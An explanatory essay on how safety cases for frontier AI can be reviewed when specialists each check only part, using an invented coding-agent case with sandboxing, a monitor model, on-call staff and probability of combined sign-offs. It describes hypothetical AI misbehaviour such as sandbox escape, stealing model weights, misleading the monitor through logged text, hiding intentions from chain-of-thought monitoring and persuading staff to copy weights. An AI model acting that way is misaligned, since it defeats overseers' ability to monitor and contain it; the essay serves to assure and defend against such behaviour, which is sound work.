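# Reviewing AI safety cases when each reviewer understands only part of the system

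## What a safety case is, and why its review has to be divided

A safety case is a document that sets out, step by step, the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies in nuclear power, aviation, rail and petrochemicals write safety cases before large decisions, such as whether to build, buy or license a system. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally adopted them in 1965. Developers in such industries had traditionally assured safety by showing that a design followed fixed rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that this changed because, after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that rules gave developers no incentive to examine the safety of their systems as a whole.

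Researchers, governments and several developers are now trying to apply the method to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. A safety case for such a model draws on test results, training records, monitoring, computer security and staff conduct. Some of this evidence is secret, and hardly anyone can judge all of it. A company or regulator therefore has to divide the review among people who each understand a part, then work out what their separate approvals justify.

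### Claims, arguments and evidence

To show that a system is safe, a developer needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues give this account in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, written at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that works on the safety of advanced AI.

The top-level claim is the statement about the whole system that the safety case is meant to establish. It concerns an outcome, such as "The yearly probability that this system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million." "We ran the best available tests" would not qualify, because it describes a process. Evidence consists of observable facts, such as evaluation results. The argument explains why the evidence is sufficient to believe the claim, and even specialists sometimes leave it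 out. Feakins and colleagues point to a published framework that places evidence directly beneath the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence rules out that risk.

Buhl and colleagues add a fourth element, scope, which covers the version of the system, who has access to it, which safeguards are running and when the argument expires. An argument that a model is safe behind a company's own interface does not show that the same model is safe once anyone can download it.

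Written out, the claims form a tree. This small one is adapted from a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, who do not suggest that it would be good enough for a real system:

- Top-level claim: a chatbot open to anyone with a free account does not pose unacceptable risk.
  - The model is not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm, even if it attempts to.
    - A model below certain capability "red lines" cannot cause such harm. Evidence: a record of how experts chose the red lines.
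    - This model is below every red line. Evidence: an evaluation report and a report by outside testers.
    - Better prompting and tools will not carry it over a red line within a year. Evidence: a forecast from past trends.

A reviewer checks whether the upper claims follow if the lower ones are true, which mostly takes careful reading, and whether the evidence supports the lowest claims, which may require a laboratory. In both checks, the reviewer looks for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument. The developer bears the burden of proof, so the system is treated as unsafe until the argument succeeds.

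Usually the developer writes the safety case, someone else reviews it, and a person or body with authority decides. Inside a company these could be a safety case team, an internal review team and senior management. In the AI Security Institute post by Buhl and colleagues, the reviewer is a red team, a group that attacks the argument. It either returns the document with comments or passes it to the decision-maker, who can also return it. The reviewer and the decision-maker can also be the same, as with a nuclear regulator. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 have several senior leaders review the safety case for a training run, each with a veto, as IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Outside organisations can supply evidence, check one point (by rerunning an evaluation, for example) or review the whole case.

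A risk report is looser than a safety case. In a risk report, a developer presents its evidence about a risk and may conclude that the risk is low, moderate, or not yet known. The writer of a safety case has to defend one claim and write out the steps that lead to it, so a reviewer can identify the step that fails. A reviewer of a risk report may first have to reconstruct the steps. In practice, some risk reports contain a full argument, and reviewers treat them much like safety cases.

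Both differ from a safety framework, which is a developer's company-wide policy that sets, for example, capability thresholds for all its models. A safety case for one model can build on the framework, but Buhl and colleagues say the developer must then also justify the framework and explain why a model below the thresholds is safe enough.

### An invented example: a coding agent inside an AI company

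Suppose an AI company wants to let a coding agent work on the company's own code, including the code that trains its next model. A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and changes software with little supervision. The company, the agent and all the figures are invented. The safety case's top-level claim is that the agent poses no unacceptable risk of serious sabotage, of theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or of attacks on outside systems. The claim covers six months of work on a named set of internal projects, with the listed safeguards running. Five component claims support it.

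| Part | Component claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | The agent rarely manages to escape a sandbox or hide harmful code, even when testers push it to try | Results on test tasks; specialists' attempts to draw out its full ability |
| Trained behaviour | The agent does not try to subvert its operators in the work that staff will assign to it | Training records; behaviour tests; study of the model's internals |
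| Monitoring | A second model, which reads the agent's reasoning and actions, flags nearly all serious misconduct | Trials with planted misconduct |
| Containment and access control | The agent runs in a sealed environment without live internet access and holds no password that opens the weights | Configuration records; break-in attempts by security staff |
| Human operations and incident response | Staff on call examine every flag within fifteen minutes and can stop the agent | Rotas; drills; logs of earlier incidents |

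Real developers combine safeguards in a similar way. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, meant to reduce dependence on any one of them. During training, when the company is less certain how a model will behave, it relies on sandboxing and monitoring. As the model gains wider access, the company has to rely more on the model's trained behaviour and the controls around it. A component claim may therefore matter little in one safety case but be decisive in the next.

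The five claims also depend on each other. An interface assumption is something that one part of the argument assumes about another part. For example, the monitoring team assumes that the agent states its real intentions in its written reasoning, where the second model can read them. Whether the agent does so depends on its training. OpenAI says that real models, too, are easier to monitor when they state an intention to cheat in their chain of thought (the step-by-step text that a model produces as it works). According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI therefore tells developers in its September guidelines to keep automated graders from seeing that text during training, so that models do not learn to evade the monitor. A reviewer who tests the monitor on today's agent can be right to approve it, but a change to the training process next month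 can invalidate that approval.

The assumption between monitoring and human operations is more mundane and perhaps easier to miss. The operations team has planned for at most thirty flags a shift. To reach its detection target, the monitoring team makes the monitor more sensitive, and the number rises to two hundred. Most flags now go unread, yet each team can still produce good evidence for its own claim. The monitor catches more than before, and drills run at thirty flags a shift show staff answering in time.

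### Why no reviewer covers all of it

A single reviewer of the coding agent would have to judge whether the testers drew out everything the model can do, whether the records of a training run bear on the model's later conduct, whether the computing cluster's network rules have holes, and whether tired staff answer alerts at four in the morning. Each of these is a specialty of its own. Buhl and colleagues expect frontier safety cases to mix empirical tests, mathematical forecasts, formal proofs, expert judgement and documents about plans and procedures. They also see difficulty in finding reviewers who are both expert and independent. An ethics board, for example, is further removed from the product than an internal safety team, but it may have less time and less hands-on experience with the models.

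In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements that divide such work among four outside organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

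Even a reviewer with all of these skills would run out of time. Safety cases can be long, with analyses of the whole system and of single components, and they cite test scripts, transcripts and logs. Buhl and colleagues ask reviewers to verify only selected pieces of evidence. According to the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, or about twenty-four person-months if all of them work full time. They will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. In the coding-agent example, those claims would cover the trained behaviour and part of the monitoring. Reviewers also have to repeat the work, because a safety case is supposed to change with the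 system, at regular intervals or after events such as the discovery of a new way around a safeguard.

Confidentiality is the third obstacle. Safety cases for frontier models will probably contain trade secrets and other sensitive material, and a frank account of a sandbox's weaknesses would help an attacker. Developers deal with this through redaction, which removes confidential material from the version others will read, and attestation, in which the developer formally states that a fact is true when the reviewer cannot publish or check the evidence. Apollo has accepted both. OpenAI may request redactions, and Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Hiring more people would ease a shortage of skill or time but would do little about secrecy, which also affects everyone who later relies on the review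 without having seen the evidence.

Dividing a safety case has drawbacks, and some specialists oppose it. Feakins and colleagues criticise proposals for separate documents, such as a safety case for the first phase of training alone, because they think the value of a safety case lies in looking at the whole system. Buhl and colleagues concede that frontier AI has many features of a complex system, and in some complex systems the parts interact so much that nobody can analyse them separately. The criticism from Feakins and colleagues applies to dividing the argument, and a company can keep a single argument while dividing only the work of checking it. But however the document is organised, a reviewer who sees only one part will miss a flaw that arises from how two parts interact.

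### What a signature can mean

Suppose a security specialist reviews the coding agent's containment and approves it. Her approval is a partial sign-off, because it covers only the claims she examined. It becomes a conditional sign-off if she also lists what she had to assume about the other parts, for instance that the capability tests did not understate the agent's skill at breaking out. Someone can then check those assumptions.

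She could not judge whether the parts fit together. Someone has to compare the thirty flags with the two hundred and check whether the five component claims, if all true, establish the top-level claim. The person or team who does this, called an integrating reviewer, needs less depth in any one field but needs access to every part, which confidentiality may well prevent.

Someone must also decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which no test can settle. Some other industries use several risk thresholds. Risk above one level is unacceptable, risk below another needs no further work, and in between the operator must take every reasonable measure to reduce it. Regulators typically set such objectives where the law requires a safety case. Where the developer sets its own, Buhl and colleagues want reviewers to assess that choice too. A security specialist has no special authority to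 say how much risk the public should bear, and her employer should not treat her signature as a judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable.

A board that receives five forms marked "approved" can easily take them as an answer to all of this. Company policies are not always clear either. OpenAI states that at each stage it evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient for a model's capabilities and access. It says an internal Safety Advisory Group may review these determinations and a board committee may oversee them. "Sufficient" covers both whether the protections work together and whether the remaining risk is tolerable, and two people can agree on the first but not the second.

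### The charge of false assurance

Critics have long argued that safety cases do harm by giving a false sense of assurance. An adequate safety case is very hard to write and review, so a weak one can pass and leave the decision-maker more confident than she would have been without one. The assurance field calls this "paper safety", an exercise in which people fill in and stamp documents to confirm what they had already decided. Feakins and colleagues report a related worry from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that making safety cases has bad effects on the thinking of those who do it, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

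Feakins and colleagues reply that paper safety results from doing safety cases badly. In a proper safety case, engineers start at the design stage and record how they found and reduced hazards over the life of the system, which already involves collecting the evidence Greenblatt asks for. They add that much current work on AI safety cases does not meet this standard. The people doing this work tend to argue that a finished model is safe to release because testers found nothing wrong with it, whereas an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, where testing is one step among many.

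Buhl and colleagues defend the method on other grounds. Writing an argument down lets other people find its faults and see what else has to change when a piece of evidence fails. Buhl and colleagues admit that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that such evidence is difficult to produce. Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, which is some evidence that they are, but practitioners would also find it hardest to notice if a safety case had misled them.

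These replies make a fair case for the method, but review remains difficult, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge. Based on other industries, they consider a capable review body essential and say decision-makers should be wary of relying heavily on safety cases until one exists. Divided review makes the objection harder to answer. Five competent people can each honestly sign off on their own part of the coding agent's safety case, and the company can still be wrong about the whole, with five signatures to reassure it instead of one.

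In late 2026, developers were still beginning to use safety cases. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The guidelines did not cover deployment. By 18 November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks, but Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute have acknowledged that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct one for a frontier system.

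## How a safety argument is split into parts and joined again

A traditional safety case for an aircraft system describes one fixed arrangement of parts, so changing that arrangement can force engineers to reassess the whole document. This was becoming a serious obstacle around 2000, as manufacturers moved to integrated modular avionics, in which many programs share the same processors and engineers can move a program from one processor to another. Writing a safety case for every possible arrangement would have cost far too much. Kelly (2001), in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, proposed dividing the argument along the same lines as the hardware and software. Engineers who replace one part of the system could replace the matching part of the argument and leave the rest alone.

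Kelly was mainly concerned with the cost of maintenance. His method also suits a review in which nobody understands the whole system, because each team has to write down what it needs from the others.

### Modules and their interfaces

A module is a part of the safety case with its own claims, argument, evidence and context. Context means the conditions under which the argument holds, such as the system's version or operating temperatures. A module may support a claim higher up, as the coding agent's monitoring module supports the claim that the agent poses no unacceptable risk. It may also establish a claim that another module relies on. For example, one team argues that staff have identified every hazard, and another team assumes this when arguing that every identified hazard is under control.

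Each module has an interface, which lists what people working on other modules need to know about it. Kelly's interface has seven entries:

- the claims that the module establishes;
- the evidence it contains;
- the context it defines;
- the claims that some other module, not yet named, still has to support;
- the claims, the evidence and the context that it takes from named modules (three entries).

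Kelly wants each module to list its evidence and context as well as its claims, even though listing only the claims would be simpler, because modules can contradict each other in their evidence or context. If one team assumes an operating temperature of 10–20°C and another assumes 20–30°C, both arguments may be sound, but together they cover only a system running at exactly 20°C. Kelly warns that undeclared assumptions can make reusing a component dangerous. His example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up on its first flight in 1996 while running software from an earlier rocket.

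Many engineers draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language from the University of York in which rectangles hold claims and circles refer to evidence. The modular extension of GSN, set out in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Community Standard* (2021), has a symbol called an "away goal" for a claim borrowed from another module. An author copies the claim word for word, adds the other module's name, and normally may not argue for the claim herself. She can borrow only claims marked as public in the other module. By borrowing a claim, she also asserts that the conditions attached to it are consistent with her own, though she may not be able to know whether they are.

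The owner of a module can also publish a narrower interface that hides the internal argument, provided it includes all the context relevant to the published claims. An AI company could use this to show an outside reviewer what its sandbox guarantees without revealing how the sandbox works. But sometimes the context is itself sensitive: if logging has been tested only on ordinary servers, the reviewer needs to know that, but the same information could help an attacker.

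### Joining two modules

To join two modules by Kelly's method, an engineer first matches the claims each module needs with the claims the other establishes. The engineer then checks that the modules' evidence and context are consistent, and that everything one module refers to in the other exists. To join more than two, the engineer joins any two and then adds the others one at a time, in any order.

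The consistency check is hard to do. In one of Kelly's examples, the evidence in one module assumes that two components are independent, while a model of the system in another module clearly shows that one depends on the other. A specialist who read only one of these modules would have no reason to object.

When two modules match, the engineers record the result in a contract. Kelly's version is a table listing the modules, the matched claims, the context and evidence that the engineers consider consistent, and the cross-references they have resolved. The Industrial Avionics Working Group, a consortium of aerospace companies, tried these tables on an aircraft system in a study that the UK Ministry of Defence funded in 2006. *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*, by Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, reports that the engineers found the tables difficult to use. It was unclear what the tables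 should cover, and they had no place to explain how one claim supports another. The group, working with Kelly, therefore proposed writing each contract as a short argument with its own justification. The GSN standard now includes such contracts, though it still allows a table for simple cases.

The group also found that context is harder to handle than it appears in Kelly's table. A claim inherits conditions from the claims above it, and a limit far below it can narrow what it establishes. In the group's example, one module contains the claim that the aircraft's computer keeps programs in separate partitions, but a note lower down restricts the supporting argument to two named partitions. Anyone who borrows the claim must also accept that restriction. Specialists from different fields rarely describe their conditions in the same terms, so it is unrealistic to expect the two modules' lists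 to match. Fenn and colleagues ask instead that the borrowed claim be strong enough under the conditions in which the borrower uses it, and that both sets of conditions can hold at once. They admit that assessing this remains a complex problem.

They also note that the person who joins the modules may need to see claims that the modules' owners have kept private, and then ask the owners to make them public. An integrating reviewer would therefore be at a serious disadvantage if she saw only the published interfaces.

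### A contract for the coding agent

The contract below joins the monitoring and containment modules of the coding agent. It follows Kelly's table but adds the reasoning that the avionics group found missing and a few entries for reviewers. All the figures are invented.

| Entry | Agreed text |
|---|---|
| Parties | Containment module (owner: head of security); monitoring module (owner: head of monitoring) |
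| Scope | Version 1 of the agent and of the monitor; the named internal projects; six months; ordinary servers only |
| Containment guarantees | (a) Everything the agent writes or runs reaches a log within five seconds, and the agent cannot alter that log. (b) The agent needs at least twenty minutes of active attempts to break out of the sandbox |
| Containment assumes | The capability tests did not understate the agent's skill at breaking out |
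| Monitoring guarantees | The monitor flags at least 95 percent of break-out attempts within two minutes of their first appearance in the log |
| Monitoring assumes | The log is complete and unaltered (supported by containment); the agent states its real intentions in its written reasoning (supported by trained behaviour) |
| Joint claim | Staff stop every flagged break-out attempt before it succeeds |
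| Reasoning | Five seconds to log, two minutes to flag, fifteen to read the flag and one to stop the agent make just over eighteen minutes, which is less than twenty |
| Support still needed | Human operations: staff read every flag within fifteen minutes and stop the agent within one more, at up to thirty flags a shift |
| Evidence held consistent | Break-in attempts by security staff and trials with planted misconduct, all on version 1 with the same sandbox settings |
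| Not covered | Attempts that the monitor misses; work on the training cluster, where nobody has tested the log |
| Reopen when | The agent, monitor, log or sandbox changes; flags exceed thirty a shift; new tests change any figure above |

Neither owner could have established the joint claim alone. The security team knows about the twenty minutes, the monitoring team about the two, and the operations team about the fifteen. Only someone who combines the three teams' figures can see that the margin is less than two minutes. The contract also shows what the teams have left unresolved. One break-out attempt in twenty may go unflagged, and the sandbox is only guaranteed to delay the agent, so the system-level argument has to address those attempts in some other way.

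### What each side has to prove

The logic behind such contracts comes from computer science, where programmers use assume-guarantee reasoning to check large programs in parts. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024), of the Norwegian assurance company DNV, apply it to safety cases in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*. They write a contract as a pair K = (A, G), where A is a set of assumptions and G is a guarantee. The specialists responsible for a component have to show that if every assumption in A is true, then G is true. They do not have to show that the assumptions are true, but someone has to show that each one follows from a guarantee given elsewhere or from an assumption that the system as a whole is allowed to make.

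McGeorge and Glomsrud put each of these joins in a small separate module. Their example, a system with three components, needs four modules for the components and the whole system, plus four for the joins, so half of the modules concern connections that no component specialist covers. The specialists do not need to know the theory of contracts, because the contract lists what they must argue for.

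The method also allows a component to be replaced if the new one guarantees at least as much and assumes no more. For example, a monitor that raises its flags in one minute can replace one that takes two. An equally fast monitor that also needs access to the agent's internal activity does not automatically qualify, because someone else now has to provide that access securely.

Assumptions can also be circular. Suppose the two teams had written a careless contract. The monitoring team promises to catch break-out attempts if containment holds, since an agent outside the sandbox could delete its own log. The security team promises that containment holds if the monitor catches break-out attempts. Both promises can be true, and both reviewers can approve them, even though neither safeguard works, because each promise only applies when the other safeguard works.

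The GSN standard forbids an argument in which a claim directly or indirectly supports itself. Kelly points out that two modules may still support each other through different claims. The contract above avoids a circle because the security team has to establish guarantee (a), about the log, without relying on the monitor, perhaps by showing that the link to the log carries data in only one direction. Monitoring then relies on the log, and the joint claim relies on monitoring.

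Some circular arguments are sound if they take time into account. Suppose both safeguards work at the start, and each team proves that if both have worked up to now, its own will work for the next minute. By mathematical induction, both then keep working. But each team can assume only that the other safeguard has worked so far, so the monitoring team has to show that the monitor survives the next minute even if containment fails during that minute. This would be false if a single software flaw let the agent leave the sandbox and erase the log at the same moment. Such a flaw is a common cause, meaning one fault that makes several safeguards fail together. Looking for it requires knowledge of both safeguards.

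### Leveson's objection: safety may belong to the whole

According to the theory that McGeorge and Glomsrud use, sound components and sound joins are enough to establish the system's guarantee, but they don't protect against a danger that nobody wrote into a guarantee. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long objected to decomposition on related grounds. In her systems-theoretic view, safety is an emergent property, which means it arises from how the parts interact and how people control them. A system can cause an accident even if every component works as specified, so engineers who divide the system and show that each part is reliable may miss what makes it dangerous. The coding agent's monitor is a small example of this, because it overwhelms the on-call staff once its owners make it more sensitive.

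*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), by two specialists in critical systems who favour safety cases, reports that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to check that a system met its safety requirements. It traces accidents to an earlier step, in which engineers decide whether the requirements cover all the hazards. Before the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, engineers had not dealt with the danger from a single faulty sensor measuring the wing's angle to the airflow. For the same reason, the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but approves software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft.

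Bloomfield and Rushby nevertheless accept that engineers can divide a system, provided they analyse the whole first. Engineers describe the environment and what the system should do in it, then look for circumstances in which the two together could cause harm. From these hazards they derive safety requirements, check that the requirements deal with every hazard, and only then specify how the system and its components will work. They repeat these steps as new hazards appear. For example, a fire extinguisher added to deal with one hazard can fail and so create another. Engineers who notice a danger while building a component report it to the systems engineers, who may add a hazard and repeat the analysis. The contracts between components therefore come from the hazard analysis. For the coding agent, engineers would use this analysis to set the detection rate and the limit on flags together,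 before the monitoring team began its work.

Kelly calls it a misconception that a modular safety case cannot deal with the behaviour of the whole system. He argues that interactions and combined effects can have their own modules. Engineers can argue about the parts separately only to the extent that the parts are independent. Bate and Kelly (2003) say that engineers who want to make a modular argument have to design the system with properties such as independence in mind.

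To find interactions, Kelly distinguishes between intended and unintended influences among components, following a European railway standard. For example, one device may unintentionally cause electrical interference in another. Unintended influence can also travel along an intended connection, as when a faulty processor floods a shared data line. The coding agent's log is one such connection. The monitor is a language model that reads what the agent writes, so the agent might be able to write something that misleads the monitor. The log would still be complete and unaltered, as containment guarantees, and the contract would not cover the problem.

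The reply to Leveson works only if somebody finds the relevant interactions, which is harder for frontier AI than for aviation. Bloomfield and Rushby say that a general-purpose model's eventual environment is often unknown and that engineers lack a detailed understanding of how a learned model works. They also consider dividing a system into parts a much less successful strategy for failures in which normal variations in several parts happen to coincide. An AI company can divide the checking of components among specialists with some confidence, but it has much less reason to divide the hazard analysis, where a mistake affects every contract that follows.

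### The BIG argument

In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) at the University of York present a template that starts with how all the arguments about an AI system's safety fit together. BIG stands for balanced (weighing safety against other ethical principles), integrated (connecting technical claims to social ones) and grounded (tying both to established safety practice).

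The top level of the safety case is an ethical argument about who benefits from the system and who bears its risks. The next level has one or more system arguments, which address the hazards of the AI in its real setting, including the people who operate it. The bottom level has arguments about the models themselves, and much research on frontier AI safety cases concentrates there. Habli and colleagues consider that work essential but incomplete, because a model can cause harm only as part of a larger system or social setting.

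A satellite that detects wildfires illustrates the middle level. Engineers identified two hazards. Emergency services might miss a fire, or they might send crews to a fire that does not exist. Each hazard led to requirements. The service must identify 95 percent of the active fires that the satellite's instrument records in the region, and it must raise no more false alarms than an existing service, which averages 52 a month. A model developer who saw only the first requirement could meet it by raising more alarms. Because the requirements come from an analysis of the whole service, the developer has to meet both.

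The template requires an ethical argument that no group bears only the risk, a question that none of the coding agent's five component reviews covers. If the agent attacked outside systems, the victims would be people who gain nothing from it and had no say in its use.

The York template uses the modular form of GSN, so its whole-system view is compatible with dividing the work. But it is only a template, and Habli and colleagues acknowledge that few practical methods exist for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements. The template also leaves open how strictly reviewers should judge each step, which is the main concern of Assurance 2.0.

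### Assurance 2.0: warrants, theories and doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby developed Assurance 2.0 because they found that people often use safety cases with too little scepticism. They regard complacency and confirmation bias as the main dangers. Under Assurance 2.0, someone writing a safety case may use only five kinds of step: making a claim more precise, substituting one claim for another, splitting a claim into parts, calculating a result, and bringing in evidence.

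Each step generally has to be deductive, which means that the upper claim cannot be false if the lower ones are true. The author writes down any other condition needed for this as a side-claim, which serves as a warrant, the reason the premises support the conclusion. In the coding agent's safety case, the step from the five component claims to the top-level claim needs a side-claim such as "every route to sabotage, theft of the weights or an outside attack passes through at least one of the five safeguards." This is easy to doubt once it is written down, because the agent might persuade an employee to copy the weights, and none of the five safeguards covers that.

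Assurance 2.0 also separates what a test measured from what the author wants to conclude. For example, "The monitor flagged 97 of 100 planted attempts" is a measurement, and "The monitor flags nearly all serious misconduct" is the useful claim. The author connects the two with a theory, a standard argument that experts have ideally approved beforehand, explaining why this kind of test supports this kind of claim. Later reviewers then only have to check that the theory applies. They should also ask whether the result would be just as likely if the claim were false, as it would be if the planted attempts were unusually easy to spot. Bloomfield and Rushby worry that AI assurance lacks theories adequate to its claims, so reviewers of AI systems will often have to assess the theory as well as its use.

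In Assurance 2.0, a defeater is a claim that gives a specific reason for doubt. It can target any part of the argument, and people can argue for or against it. Authors may keep a refuted defeater in the file so that later reviewers with the same doubt can see that someone has already considered it. In a finished safety case, the authors have refuted every defeater or accepted it as a residual risk.

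The GSN standard has similar symbols for challenges and warns reviewers to apply them to the right part of an argument. Suppose a reviewer suspects that the agent can write text that misleads the monitor, and that the trials never tested this. The trial results are still true, so she should challenge the step from the results to the useful claim. Crossing out the results themselves would also damage any other argument that uses them properly.

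Reviewers accept a step, or the whole argument, only if it is indefeasible, meaning that they cannot conceive of any new information that would change their judgment. This standard is demanding, and dividing the review makes it harder to apply because what people can conceive of depends on what they know. A monitoring specialist may have no doubts left about her monitor only because she doesn't know that the security team shortens long log entries to save space. Two specialists who each have no doubts left may therefore find a new one when they talk to each other.

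| What has to be checked | A specialist alone | Someone who sees several parts |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a test produced the reported result | Yes | Not needed |
| Whether a theory is sound in its own field | Yes | Not needed |
| Whether the theory applies to this system | Partly | Yes, if it relies on another component |
| Whether a component's guarantee follows from its assumptions | Yes | Not needed |
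| Whether another component satisfies those assumptions | No | Yes |
| Whether the component claims cover every hazard | No | Yes |
| A defeater that concerns one component | Yes | Only if its effects spread |
| A defeater that arises between components | Rarely | Yes |
| Whether the residual risks are acceptable together | No | Yes, with whoever has authority to accept them |

Frontier models are far from this standard. Bloomfield and Rushby say that assurance for learned components currently has to rely on methods such as random testing and red-teaming, which give very low confidence. They suggest compensating through the system's design, for example by adding a guard, which is a separate, simpler component that checks the model's behaviour and that engineers can assure much more strongly. For the coding agent, this would mean relying less on trained behaviour and more on containment.

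### What a model update reopens

Engineers have long struggled to keep safety cases up to date. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* attributes this mainly to the lack of a methodical way to examine how a change affects the argument. With modules and contracts, engineers can trace those effects through the links between modules. Kelly distinguishes changes by how far they spread. If programmers rewrite one aircraft program and it still meets its contracts, only its module needs revision. If the program now interacts differently with another, the module on interactions needs revision too. A change to how all programs share memory can affect almost every module.

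Suppose that the AI company replaces version 1 of its coding agent with version 2, which has had more training and writes better code. Nobody touches the sandbox, the monitor or the staff rota. The consequences could run as follows:

1. **Capability tests.** The results concern version 1, so the sign-off lapses. In new tests, version 2 breaks out of the sandbox in twelve minutes.
2. **Containment.** The settings are the same as before, and a reviewer who compares configuration records finds no difference. But the guarantee of twenty minutes is now false.
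3. **The joint claim.** Flagging an attempt, reading the flag and stopping the agent still take just over eighteen minutes. The claim fails even if monitoring and operations perform exactly as promised.
4. **Monitoring.** Version 2 writes shorter reasoning, and in repeated trials the monitor flags only 88 percent of attempts. The team makes it more sensitive to get back to 95.
5. **Human operations.** The number of flags rises from thirty a shift to seventy, and drills at thirty no longer show that staff can keep up.
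6. **Hazard analysis.** Version 2 can direct other agents, which creates routes to sabotage that nobody had considered.

A few findings still hold when the model changes. If security staff have confirmed that no password for the weights is stored anywhere in the sandbox, a new model does not change that fact, though it may change how much protection the fact provides. Pausing the agent automatically at every flag would remove the fifteen-minute wait, but each false alarm would then stop someone's work, staff might press for a less sensitive monitor, and both the monitoring and operations sign-offs would have to reflect the new arrangement.

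Kelly hoped that most changes would stay within one module. In his avionics example, the shared platform is stable and the programs that run on it change, so engineers can make much of the safety argument for the platform only once. In an AI company, the model may be the part that changes most often, and nearly every module depends on it. Modular safety cases will therefore probably save such a company less work than they save an aircraft manufacturer. They can still show which approvals a new model invalidates if each conditional sign-off names the model version it covers and lapses when the company replaces that version.

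## What separate approvals add up to in logic and probability

Suppose that the five specialists who review the coding agent each report 95 percent confidence in their own component claim. If the parts fit together, confidence in the whole safety case could be anywhere from 75 to 95 percent. A board member may wrongly take the five reports to mean that it is 95 percent.

Confidence in a claim is different from the risk that the claim describes. A reviewer can be 95 percent confident that the yearly probability of a catastrophe is below one in ten million. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares the 95 percent to the record of a weather forecaster whose predictions of sunshine are right nineteen times out of twenty.

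### When every claim has to be true

The argument for the coding agent fails if any of its five component claims is false, and each claim has a 5 percent chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false cannot exceed the sum of the five chances, which is 25 percent. Therefore:

P(all five true) ≥ 1 − 5 × 0.05 = 0.75

This minimum holds however the claims are related. Confidence that all five are true is exactly 75 percent if at most one claim can be false at a time. If the claims are independent, it is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. It cannot be higher than 95 percent, because five claims are never more likely to be true together than any one of them is alone. It reaches 95 percent if a common cause accounts for all the doubt, so that the claims are either all true or all false.

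These figures leave out anything that no reviewer examined. The monitoring specialist assumed that the agent's written reasoning states its real intentions. If nobody checked this interface assumption and the board thinks it is 90 percent likely to be true, it becomes a sixth claim in the calculation.

| Claims that must all be true | Guaranteed minimum | If independent | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
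| Five at 95% | 75% | 77% | 95% |
| The same five and an interface assumption at 90% | 65% | 70% | 90% |
| The same five and an assumption that nobody can put a figure on | 0% | Unknown | 95% |
| Fifty at 99% | 50% | 61% | 99% |

The sum should also include any doubt about whether the component claims are together sufficient for the top-level claim. But low confidence in a safety case does not show that the agent is dangerous, because the agent may be harmless even if the argument for its safety fails.

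Conditional sign-offs make the calculation more exact. Suppose the security specialist is 95 percent confident that the log is complete, and the monitoring specialist is 95 percent confident in her monitor, assuming the log is complete. The probability that both claims are true is then 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent, whether or not the claims are independent. The same multiplication works for five claims if they can be ordered so that each reviewer states her confidence assuming all the earlier claims are true. No such order exists if the reviewers' assumptions are circular.

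A few percentage points of doubt about an argument can matter more than the risk the argument describes. Suppose a safety case puts the yearly probability of a catastrophe at one in ten million, the board is 75 percent confident in the argument, and the true probability would be one in a thousand if the argument were wrong. The board then faces a yearly risk of about one in four thousand, 2,500 times the stated figure.

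### Five signatures and five checks

Five reviewers who sign a safety case may have all examined the same claim, or each examined a different one. Suppose a reviewer who examines a flawed claim finds the flaw 60 percent of the time. If all five examine that claim independently, the probability that they all miss the flaw is 0.4⁵, or about 1 percent. If only one of them examines it, the probability of missing the flaw is 40 percent.

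If each of the coding agent's five parts contains one flaw, five specialists who each review only their own part will miss two of the flaws on average. The company can't have everyone examine everything, but a little overlap helps. If each of the other four specialists has a 10 percent chance of noticing a flaw outside her field, the probability that everyone misses it falls from 40 to 26 percent.

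The 1 percent figure depends on the five reviewers missing flaws independently. Engineers who build backup systems learned in the 1980s that assuming independence can be unsafe.

### When one working safeguard is enough

Under the contract between monitoring and containment, staff need both to work. Other safeguards back each other up. If the agent tries to send stolen code to an outside server, harm follows only if the monitor misses the attempt and the network block also fails. Suppose each fails in one attempt out of a hundred. Both will fail in one attempt out of 10,000 only if their failures are independent.

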